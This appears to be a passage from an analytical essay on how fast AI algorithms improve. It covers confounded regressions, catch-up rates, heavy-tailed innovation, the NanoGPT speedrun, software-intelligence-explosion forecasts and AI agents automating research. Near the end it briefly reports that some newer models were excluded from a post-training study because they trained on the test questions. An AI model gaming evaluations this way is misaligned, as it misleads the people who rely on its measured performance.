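Suppose the most skilled labs also have the biggest datasets. Their low losses come from both skill and data, but the regression attributes them to data alone. It therefore overestimates how much the yearly growth in data reduced losses, and underestimates the contribution of better methods.

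Developers with better algorithms could instead use less data. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's methods are good enough to beat xAI's with a modest dataset. If Anthropic only wants the leading model, it has no reason to use more data. Data would then look less useful than it is, and the estimated rate of progress would be too high.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on an assumption about how much labs differ, which nobody has measured.

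Controlled experiments put b at about 0.37, while the 2024 regression puts it at about 0.04, which hints that the regression overstates progress. On a first pass, Whitfill estimates that it does so about ninefold, and Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal.

Selection can't plausibly explain the whole gap. In Whitfill's simplified model, if the estimate of b is nine times too small, the estimate of q + g is nine times too large. Correcting the regression's q of about 0.9 for this error would imply that methods got worse every year if datasets grew by more than about 12 percent a year, and they grew far faster than that. Some of the gap must therefore have another cause, such as the range of model sizes in the sample, which is Ho and colleagues' explanation.

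The regression by Mertens and colleagues partly addresses this problem by including a separate term for each developer. Their estimated gain shared across developers is 7.5-fold, which works out to about 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of their first and last periods. For major developers alone, the estimate is 1.6-fold a year, but it is very uncertain. The separate terms don't help if a lab improves its methods and then raises its budget.

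### Catching up with a capability and advancing the frontier

Tracking which model reaches an existing capability with the least compute measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for that capability falls. Frontier progress is how far improved methods raise the best capability available with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be much faster because later developers can train on the leading model's outputs, may learn how it was built, and know that the goal is reachable.

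The first model to reach a capability may also have used far more compute than it needed. Suppose a lab uses five times the compute a competent rival would have. Over the next year, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3, and distillation cuts it by another factor of 2. The most compute-efficient model at that level then needs 30 times less compute than the original, although the methods for building a new frontier model improved only 3-fold.

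Comparing real models can give even more extreme rates. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that monthly reduction over a year gives a 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, reduction in training compute. One of Scher's trend lines starts with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute.

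A reader suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B largely explained Scher's results. Without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so these two inefficient models aren't the main explanation. But Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after allowing for developer and date. If an average model reaches a score first and an unusually efficient one matches it later, the difference in the compute they used looks like progress over time.

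Comparisons over longer periods should be less affected by this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and scored far higher on MMLU. Ho compares the two models and calculates a gain of only 2- to 5-fold a year.

The catch-up rate matters for some proposed regulations because they apply only to training runs above a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for this rate. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about four years at the low end and in 13 or 14 months at the high end. Forecasting how far research could push the best models on existing chips requires the frontier rate instead, so the 60-fold figure doesn't apply.

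### Undisclosed compute and tuned benchmarks

Leading labs rarely publish their training compute, and outside estimates can be badly wrong. These errors especially affect analyses that track the model trained with the least compute, because a model whose compute is underestimated can easily be mistaken for it. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200-fold because of a few mistaken entries.

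Missing models can also distort the trend. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no usable estimate of its compute, so the trend line started too high and fell too steeply. In a regression, random errors in compute make capability look less dependent on compute, which lowers k and therefore implies faster progress.

Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one major lab had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the first group, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large.

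This supports the models' overall ranking more than it supports the yearly rate. If the 0.12 points built up within a single year, removing them would cut the paper's main estimate from about 6-fold to about 3-fold. Labs may also train for skills that help on both sets of benchmarks.

The choice of test affects other estimates too. When Mertens and colleagues switched from MMLU-Pro to a set of hard maths problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. They suspect that some developers had targeted maths. Scher's index includes many tool-use tasks, which almost nobody was training models for in 2023, so it makes older models look worse than they did at the time.

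### What experiments could add

Released models are good evidence of catch-up, since they show what developers achieved and with roughly how much compute, but they reveal little about why it happened or what would have happened with different budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that labs may have developed methods that suit large runs because their budgets kept growing. With fixed budgets, they might have found methods that work better in small runs, but a regression on past models cannot show whether they would have.

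Experiments can separate these causes because the researcher decides who gets how much compute. The proposals in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) include isolating the effect of data, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, and testing whether methods found in small runs still work in large ones. Whitfill also suggests looking for natural experiments, in which something changes a lab's compute without changing its methods. A delayed chip delivery might be one example.

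The most useful experiment would probably be to train models with a complete recipe from 2023 and one from 2026, each at several compute budgets from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and score them on new tasks that neither recipe's developers had seen. Each recipe would include its own data and post-training, and the budgets would count any compute used for teacher models. The gap between the two curves of score against compute would give the compute saving at each budget. Their slopes would replace the value of k, which now moves the estimate from under 3-fold to 20-fold. This would extend the 2026 experiment, which used seven recipes and seven datasets, to larger budgets and to post-training.

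At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million, which a well-funded institute could afford. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million, and the best training recipes are secret, so a test at the frontier would need a leading lab's cooperation.

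## How unequal innovations are, and what that means for automated research

Estimates of the yearly rate of progress measure the total gain from better methods, but not the number of inventions behind it. Researchers disagree about whether the gain came from a steady accumulation of small improvements or nearly all from a few large ones. Ten improvements of 1.2x multiply to 6.2x. Matching the 352x that Gundlach's team attributes to the transformer would take about 32 of them, provided that none reduced the gain from another.

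How much AI systems could speed up research depends partly on how unequal innovations are. One of their main advantages is that they can try very many ideas, which helps much more if a few ideas are far better than the rest.

### Skewed or heavy-tailed?

A distribution is skewed if it is lopsided, with many small values and fewer large ones. It is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x also falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The exponential distribution itself is skewed but has a thin tail. If the average idea has a value of 1, then

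exponential: chance of exceeding x = e^(−x)

The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution:

Pareto: chance of exceeding x = (m/x)^a

Here m is the smallest possible value and a is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. With a = 2 and m = 0.5, the average is again 1.

| Value of an idea | Exponential | Pareto, index 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5 times the average | 1 in 148 | 1 in 100 |
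| Over 10 times | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Over 20 times | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 1,600 |

The two distributions are hard to tell apart in a sample of a few dozen ideas, because they differ mainly in how often they produce rare values, and a sample that small probably won't contain any.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun provides the most detailed public list of how much individual innovations help. Contestants race to train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28, the loss that Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 reached. The model is allowed about 124 million parameters per token. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes.

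Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists 76 improvements since January 2025. The median one cut the time by about 1 percent, and only five cut it by more than 5 percent. The last two are far larger than the others:

| Improvements | Time | Speedup | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 74 | 214.2 s to 67.6 s | 3.2× | 33% |
| The 75th | 67.6 s to 39.9 s | 1.7× | 15% |
| The 76th, in October 2026 | 39.9 s to 6.7 s | 6.0× | 51% |

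The 76th is Brunborg's own. The computer's ordinary processors had been mostly idle during training, so Brunborg used them to build a table that records which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Most of the gain comes from ordinary short phrases, but the difference is also large on certain rarely repeated passages, such as excerpts from *Moby-Dick*. On those passages, the record-setting model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints.

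Gundlach analysed the contest before these two records. Claude sorted each record into the category that fit it best, and changes to the architecture, such as new activation functions and skip connections, contributed the most. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, measured from GPT-2 in 2019. Almost all of the speedup within the contest came from using fewer FLOP. That may no longer be true, since the 75th record includes more 8-bit arithmetic and a faster way of launching work on the chips. Gundlach had also warned that as runs got shorter, elapsed time would become a worse measure than FLOP.

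The earlier progress came from small changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that together saved 28 seconds during one stretch of 2025. Each saved between half a second and 4 seconds, and the two largest accounted for 8 seconds of the total.

It is unclear how much of this would help a leading lab. Gundlach finds similar, though slightly smaller, gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but reports that Jordan, who founded the contest, expects some of the tricks not to scale. Some, such as a learning rate tuned for this model, may work only at one size. The speedrun rate would imply a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, compared with the 2.85-fold gain predicted from the experiments by Gundlach's team. Gundlach suspects that contestants have tuned their methods too closely to the benchmark and that the experiments missed some innovations.

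The same doubt applies to Brunborg's hints. The small model trains on only part of the text in the table, so the hints give it information it would otherwise lack. A large model that has trained on all of that text would probably gain less, although models memorize rare passages poorly.

### Amodei's multipliers

The compute multipliers Amodei describes are also uneven. Some are 1.2x, some are 2x, and the largest, 10x, appear only "every once in a while", as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He doesn't say how often each size appears, so we can't tell whether the small or the large ones matter more.

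At Amodei's guess of 4x a year, five years of progress would bring a 1,024-fold gain. One combination that produces it is:

| Size | Number in five years | Combined gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1 | 10× | 33% |
| 2× | 3 | 8× | 30% |
| 1.2× | 14 | 12.8× | 37% |

The numbers in the second column are invented, but they show that rare tenfold gains don't have to make up most of the total. If the lab found one every two years instead, they would make up more than 80 percent.

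Byrnes suspects that the yearly rate counts some gains twice. That would weaken the case that large multipliers arrive steadily more than the case that they exist, because a tenfold gain in one year is compatible with slow progress in most others.

This reflects an older disagreement about how much is left to find. One view, which Byrnes loosely associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow, unless they change the problem. The other is that a huge number of improvements remain, which would take thousands of person-years to find and would together save orders of magnitude of compute. Byrnes thinks the history of language models is weak evidence for the first view. If the first view is right, more attempts at the same kind of improvement will soon bring very little,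 and the large gains will have to come from a different kind of system.

### Is there a heavy tail at all?

The known gains are unequal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes the gains from changes that help equally at every scale as highly skewed, with a handful near or above 2x and most below 1.5x. Those numbers alone would fit a thin-tailed distribution, so the case for a heavy tail rests on the transformer and Brunborg's record.

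Both are larger than even a Pareto distribution would lead one to expect. If multipliers follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 1x, their logarithms follow an exponential one, and the largest of n innovations has an average log share of

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

Of the eight changes that Gundlach's team counted, the largest should account for about 34 percent of the total, but the transformer accounts for 72 percent. Among the speedrun's 76 improvements, the largest should account for about 6 percent, but Brunborg's accounts for 51 percent. These comparisons suggest that a few innovations are different in kind from the rest. But each list has only one such outlier, too few to estimate how often they occur.

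An outlier may also be several ideas that arrived together. The transformer combined attention, residual connections and layer normalization, all of which existed before 2017, with new ideas about how to arrange them. If six equally important ideas made up the 352x, each would account for only 2.7x. The 75th speedrun record combined at least six changes, including a new optimizer, a shallower network and a hashed table of short token sequences. That table was a step towards Brunborg's hints. However, splitting a bundle isn't always right, since its parts may do little separately.

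Published lists of innovations leave out improvements too small to be worth a paper, which makes innovations look more equal than they are. The lists also leave out failures, which doesn't affect the relative sizes of the successes, but without a count of failures nobody can tell whether finding an idea like the transformer takes a hundred attempts or a million.

The sizes also depend on the compute budget. Fitting a Pareto distribution to the eight changes gives

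a = 8 / ln(total gain)

For the same eight inventions, the tail index is 2.7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the team puts the total at about 20x, and 1.0 at the team's 2023 budget, where the total is 3,360x. The tail is therefore moderate in small runs but extremely heavy in large ones, where the index is low enough that the distribution has no finite average. With only eight observations, each index has a standard error of about 35 percent.

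Economists have much larger samples. In 2000, Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight datasets on the value of inventions and innovations, and found that the top tenth in each accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of the total value. The top tenth's share would be 33 percent under an exponential distribution and 32 percent under a Pareto distribution with an index of 2, although the Pareto has a heavier tail. The share is therefore a better measure of overall inequality than of the tail. In a later study of German patents, Harhoff, Scherer and Katrin Vopel found that the best fit was a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail, but a thinner one than any Pareto distribution.

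These studies make a heavy tail plausible for AI research too. But they measure financial value, which for a patent depends on the size of its market as well as the quality of the idea. Similarly, a modest saving in compute can be worth a lot of money to a lab with a large enough budget.

### The best of n tries

Suppose a lab tries n ideas and keeps the best one. The best will typically be about as large as the value that an idea has a 1 in n chance of exceeding. For the exponential distribution, setting e^(−x) equal to 1/n gives x = ln n. For the Pareto distribution, setting (m/x)^a equal to 1/n gives x = m × n^(1/a). The exact averages, for the two distributions in the first table, are:

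| Ideas tried | Best idea, exponential | Best idea, Pareto with index 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 89 |

Each tenfold increase in tries adds about 2.3 to the value of the best idea if the tail is thin, but multiplies it by 3.2 with this Pareto tail. A ten-person research team therefore loses little by trying few ideas if the tail is thin, but a company running thousands of AI agents would have a very large advantage with the Pareto tail.

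That advantage looks smaller in doublings of effective compute. If the multipliers follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 2, ten times as many tries adds about 1.7 doublings, whether the lab goes from 10 tries to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The calculation also assumes the lab can use only one of the ideas, as when it chooses between optimizers. When ideas can be combined, a lab benefits from every good one, and many small gains together may be worth more than the largest single gain.

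Agents also tend to try variations on the same idea, so they make far fewer independent tries than runs. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), for example, agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. They worked on a version of the contest that is scored by the number of training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer, the starting weights and some settings. They lowered the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

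Stronger models later did better in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which compares 153 autonomous attempts by 18 models. The best attempt, by Claude Fable 5, cut training to 2,726 steps and closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps, so Fable saved about 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the next week or so. A thin tail would produce returns that diminish this quickly. But the rules excluded changes like Brunborg's, so the result is weak evidence about the tail of research as a whole.

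### When large ideas look ordinary in small tests

Labs can't afford to test 10,000 ideas at full scale to find the best one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that an innovation whose benefits grow with compute may look modest in a small test, and some might even look harmful.

The gain from correcting the balance between model size and training text disappears at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, then grows in larger runs. A lab that tested the correction at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and extended the trend would have dropped it. The transformer already had a clear advantage in tiny runs, so small tests would have shown its value.

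Unreliable tests remove most of the benefit of trying more ideas. Suppose the logarithms of the gains follow a bell curve, and the results of small tests have a correlation of 0.5 with the gains in large runs. The expected advantage of the top-scoring idea is then half what it would be with perfect tests. Picking the best of 1,000 ideas with these small tests would on average do only as well as picking the best of about 12 with perfect tests.

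More ideas help even less when small tests can't distinguish the large gains from small ones. Imagine that 10 of a lab's 10,000 ideas would each save a factor of 10 in a large run, but look like 1.2x gains in small tests, as do 490 others. Screening with small tests leaves 500 candidates and cuts the average number of large tests needed to find the first of the ten from about 909 to about 46. If AI agents supply ten times as many ideas of the same quality, the lab still needs about 50 large tests. If a small test takes 10¹⁸ FLOP and a large one 10²², the large tests use 98 percent of the compute in the original example, so the lab is limited by a shortage of chips for large tests, which extra ideas don't fix.

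How much compute did real innovations need? Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. Some of the results are:

| Innovation | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
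| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |

Innovations with larger gains did not need larger experiments. Developing RMSNorm took over three times as much compute as developing the transformer, although Gundlach's team measured a gain of only 1.09x from RMSNorm. The transformer's developers used one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. A quarter of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP to develop because they run the same calculation in a better way, but some of these needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

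Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. This suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop automated research. But the papers omit failed experiments and much of the later work that showed which ideas held up in large models, and finding hidden gains through that kind of work would take a lot of compute.

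The compute used to develop new innovations is also growing, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among those that used a significant amount. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in this group will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent utilization, a thousand attempts at that scale would cost about $2 billion, compared with about $80,000 for a thousand the size of the transformer's experiments. Research may require less compute than the trend implies, since researchers with more chips tend to use them. Barnett expects that with fewer chips they would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of ideas.

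## Which AI discoveries would matter most

A lab that automates its research still has to decide what its AI systems should look for. Past gains are a starting point, but the figures below cover different periods and use different measures, so they don't form a ranking.

| Category | Past gains | Ceiling | Needs bigger training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 49% more performance per dollar each year | Little left from shorter numbers, now down to 4 bits | No, but someone has to build the chips |
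| Systems efficiency | Utilization held near 40% as clusters grew | 2.5× in pretraining | No |
| Small recipe changes | 1.1× to 1.9× each in small tests | Unknown, but gains overlap | Mostly no |
| New architectures | Transformer: about 8× in tiny runs, an estimated 352× at 2023 budgets | None known | Yes, for most of the gain |
| Data | 12× from 2019 to 2025 in small runs | Finite stock of human text | No, and filtering may help large runs less |
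| Post-training | About 10× for early reasoning models | Unknown | Needs a strong base model |

Faster chips and better systems help with everything a lab does with compute. Doubling the speed of every chip doubles the size of the training run a lab can do, and the number of experiments and AI researchers it can run. Reinforcement learning has more room for such gains than pretraining, since Epoch AI assumes it has a utilization of only 5 to 20 percent.

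The value of a new architecture depends on how much the lab's compute budget will grow. Suppose one design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at every scale. A rival cuts it by only a factor of 1.2 today, but its advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. The rival pulls ahead only if training compute grows 3.7-fold, which takes about ten months at the recent rate of 5-fold a year.

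Forethought suspects that the gain from post-training also depends on scale, because a model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can reward it, and small models level off at lower scores. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

### A feedback loop from software alone

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which can then improve the software further. If this loop keeps speeding up without extra chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Whether it speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines r so that doubling cumulative research effort raises compute efficiency by a factor of 2^r. If efficiency doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2.

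Once AI systems do all the research, yearly effort rises in proportion to efficiency, A. This gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(1 − 1/r)

At r = 1 the exponent is zero and growth is steady. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
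| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms borrowed from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than two years, which is impossible. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore assumes that returns fall as software approaches its limits. It estimates that automation would first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and gives about a 60 percent chance that progress then accelerates further.

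### Is r above 1?

If effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. A rough estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, of 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for research compute and 0.85 for research labour. It gives compute about two-thirds of the weight:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

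The 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3, and corresponds to 3-fold software progress a year. Ho now thinks 10-fold is closer and expects this correction to raise estimates of r several-fold. In this formula it only doubles r, to 2.0, because the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3. Ho also cautions that progress may have been slower before the recent rise of post-training, in which case 10-fold is too high for the longer period.

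Accounting for scale-dependence lowers the estimate of r. When an old invention becomes more valuable because labs train bigger models, the calculation attributes the gain to research even though it required extra spending. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve r, and Forethought concedes that this could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion.

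Experiments also need compute. If the lab's chips stay fixed, only research labour grows, and doubling it raises total research input by a factor of 2^0.33, or 1.26. The effective value of r falls to about a third:

| Software progress per year | r if labour and compute both grow | r if only labour grows |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 10-fold, half of it (on a log scale) from larger training runs | 1.0 | 0.33 |

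Every figure in the last column is below 1, so on these assumptions the loop dies out even at Ho's faster rate. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, who thinks such an explosion is plausible, calls this compute bottleneck the best objection to the idea.

The result depends heavily on the two-thirds weight for compute, which may not hold once labour is abundant. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion requires that labour can substitute for compute and that AI systems improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect some substitution. He argues that large amounts of compute let researchers get results despite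 bugs and badly chosen settings, so researchers who make fewer mistakes would need less of it. More efficient training also reduces the compute each experiment needs, an effect the table leaves out.

Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of AI researchers have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, and that this could delay any acceleration.

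### Two readings of scale-dependence

After weighing the faster rate against the compute bottleneck, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, though still possible. Ho puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at roughly 15 percent. One reason for doubt is that if many inventions could bring huge gains on fixed compute, researchers would probably have found some by now.

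The best reply is that researchers sometimes overlook such gains for years. Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning on written reasoning would have produced interesting maths results even with GPT-3, if someone had scaled it up and got the technical details right. Ho also concedes that the bottleneck may matter less for data, so a lab might get an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning.

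Forethought's essay on scale-dependent algorithms is less definite. If efficiency at fixed compute doubled every 13 months in the past instead of every 8, it may also improve more slowly in the future. But Forethought also suggests that there may be separate pools of inventions, which become available as training budgets grow. In that case, past progress is little guide to what later pools contain. A lab that automates research once it can train with 10³² FLOP might find many inventions that would be useless at 10²⁷.

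A cap on the size of training runs would slow AI progress more than earlier estimates implied, because algorithms would also improve more slowly. *AI 2040*, by contrast, proposes letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic research. Forethought expects this plan to work badly, since larger runs make good inventions easier to recognize. For example, even a clumsy transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

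The evidence that more compute opens new pools of discoveries is weak. Larger compute budgets made the transformer and mixtures of experts more valuable, but researchers had found both in small runs. Forethought's argument that later pools will be richer rests on analogies, such as good organization helping a group of 10,000 people more than a group of 10.

### Can AI systems automate better data?

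*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the experiment with seven recipes and seven datasets, found a larger gain from data than from recipes. Greenblatt points out that much of the progress in data is easy to automate. To improve on OpenWebText, a researcher proposes a filter, trains a small model on the filtered text and checks the model's score. AI agents can repeat that loop many times without a human expert writing new text.

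Greenblatt thinks that paying experts to write examples has mattered less, since labs spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Environments for reinforcement learning have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to build and AI systems do much of the building. Patel replies that oil is only 1.5 percent of the world's economic output, yet the economy would stop without it. The analogy shows that a small budget item can be essential, but not that spending more on it would speed up progress.

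Filtering is also limited because it only selects from a finite stock of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A reader of Ho's essay for Epoch AI adds that labs will have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments by the time they automate research. The easy gains may therefore be gone before AI systems can speed up the work of finding them.

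Forethought examines two further problems:

- **The human-quality ceiling.** Labs now improve data by drawing on things people already know or have built. Once models surpass the best experts, they will have to create better examples from scratch, which takes more thinking and more compute.
- **The paradigm tax.** Models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that an AI system has just invented has no such literature, so the next model will be worse at using it.

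Forethought expects both to slow an explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. Even if every step takes 50 percent longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. In the formula above, such a slowdown lowers the constant but doesn't change r.

That argument holds only if the handicap stays the same size. If checking superhuman work gets harder with each generation, r falls as well. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers avoids this problem for a while, but it covers only part of what a model has to learn.

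Sceptics also doubt that a model trained inside a data centre can learn to run a company or negotiate a treaty, because nobody has recorded people doing this work in the detail needed for training, and the results take months to arrive. Forethought answers that the training method may transfer well to new tasks even if the trained model does not. AlphaZero, for example, used the same learning algorithm to master chess and Go. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their work for four months, a model would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

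On this view, a method that learns from as few examples as a person does would be among the most valuable discoveries, because it would ease the shortage of data in every field. Forethought admits it is unclear how much language models have improved at this. Such a method also wouldn't speed up processes such as treaty negotiations.

### What AI agents have improved so far

**Systems efficiency.** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model speeds up the code that trains a small network. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Code that experts have already tuned leaves far less room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the AI system *Aster* (2026) cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving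 how the code uses memory. Two earlier AI systems had gained 0.9 and 1.3 percent.

**Small recipe changes.** METR (2026) classified the first 77 speedrun records, which together made training 31 times as fast. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0 and new inventions only 1.6. An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of the records, and METR rates none of them as a deep idea. But recent records by people alone looked much the same, and nobody has published how many failed attempts the agents made.

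*AutoScientists* (2026) let three teams of agents modify the training program of nanochat, a small language model. The teams made seven improvements, though one only corrected the starting score for noise. The others included a different order of operations in the attention mechanism and a new final learning rate. A single agent had never proposed the attention change in 100 attempts, which suggests that dividing agents into teams can widen the search.

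Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* explains why some models did so much better than others in its 153 speedrun attempts. Most models had similar ideas, but the best ones repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Claude Fable 5 also tried combining two changes that had each done harm alone. Still, no run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect also cites a benchmark by Intology in which agents recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress, but they had only 2.7 days, and a tenth of five months is about 15 days.

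**Architecture.** In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), all 41 of the agent's design changes transferred between molecules, proteins and ordinary language, but only in models with about 10 million parameters. Results from small models may not hold in larger ones. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), mixup, which trains an image network on blends of two pictures, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in a network with 5.8 million parameters and raised it by 0.77 points in one with 22 million. The larger network also had 100 categories to learn instead of 10, so size may not be the cause. The agent carried its old settings over and rechecked them only after a person told it to.

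**Data.** *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) gives agents five rounds to choose training data for a model, then scores the model on benchmarks the agents never see, which guards against choosing data that only suits the test. Each round allows at most 15 million tokens, so its results are weak evidence about choosing trillions of tokens for pretraining.

Agents can now do post-training from start to finish. The system *Athanor* (2026) does it with public data for about $12,000, and its developers find that the clearest remaining limit is the lack of diversity in the agents' ideas.

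In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train small models. The agents changed the training algorithm, data source or order of stages between consecutive training runs only 2.1 percent of the time. They spent the rest of their effort on settings and bugs.

In a controlled test on one model, Claude Opus 4.6 closed 48.6 percent of the gap between the base model and its developer's post-trained version. With a research journal, a library of techniques and a second agent to review its work, it closed 75.1 percent. It followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details but none of the 21 about changing strategy. When a person told it to switch strategy partway through, it scored up to 17 points higher than when it continued on its own. Lim and colleagues left out newer models because their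 results varied too much or they trained on the test questions.

None of these results shows a gain that grows with training compute, and most of the tests used too narrow a range of sizes to reveal one. Anthropic's agents worked on an open safety problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and recovered 97 percent of the performance that weak supervision usually loses. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. But the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

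### From past shares to future gains

A category's past share of progress reflects how much there was to find and how hard people looked. Labs have already corrected the balance between model size and training text, so that gain is used up. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning had contributed almost nothing before 2024, then quickly became a main source of progress. Similarly, specialists in the 1980s thought linear programming solvers had little room left to improve, just before the solvers became thousands of times faster.

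Readers of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post about the experiments by Gundlach's team, disagreed about what the results imply. One argued that without the two largest changes, the rest looks like diminishing returns. Another replied that the most important architectures may still be undiscovered.

Anthropic argues that automated research doesn't have to wait for ideas as big as the transformer, because they arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental. The speedrun supports this, since changes that METR rates as shallow or moderate produced a 21-fold speedup, out of a 31-fold total. The history of pretraining supports it less well, because two changes account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach's team could explain.

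To choose what to work on, a lab needs to know how much the next unit of compute would gain in each category, rather than the average past gain. If a week of agents' work on data now saves 2 percent and a week on optimizers saves 5 percent, the lab should work on optimizers, even if data brought most of the earlier progress. It could measure these gains by giving agents equal budgets in each category, then move compute towards whichever improves fastest.

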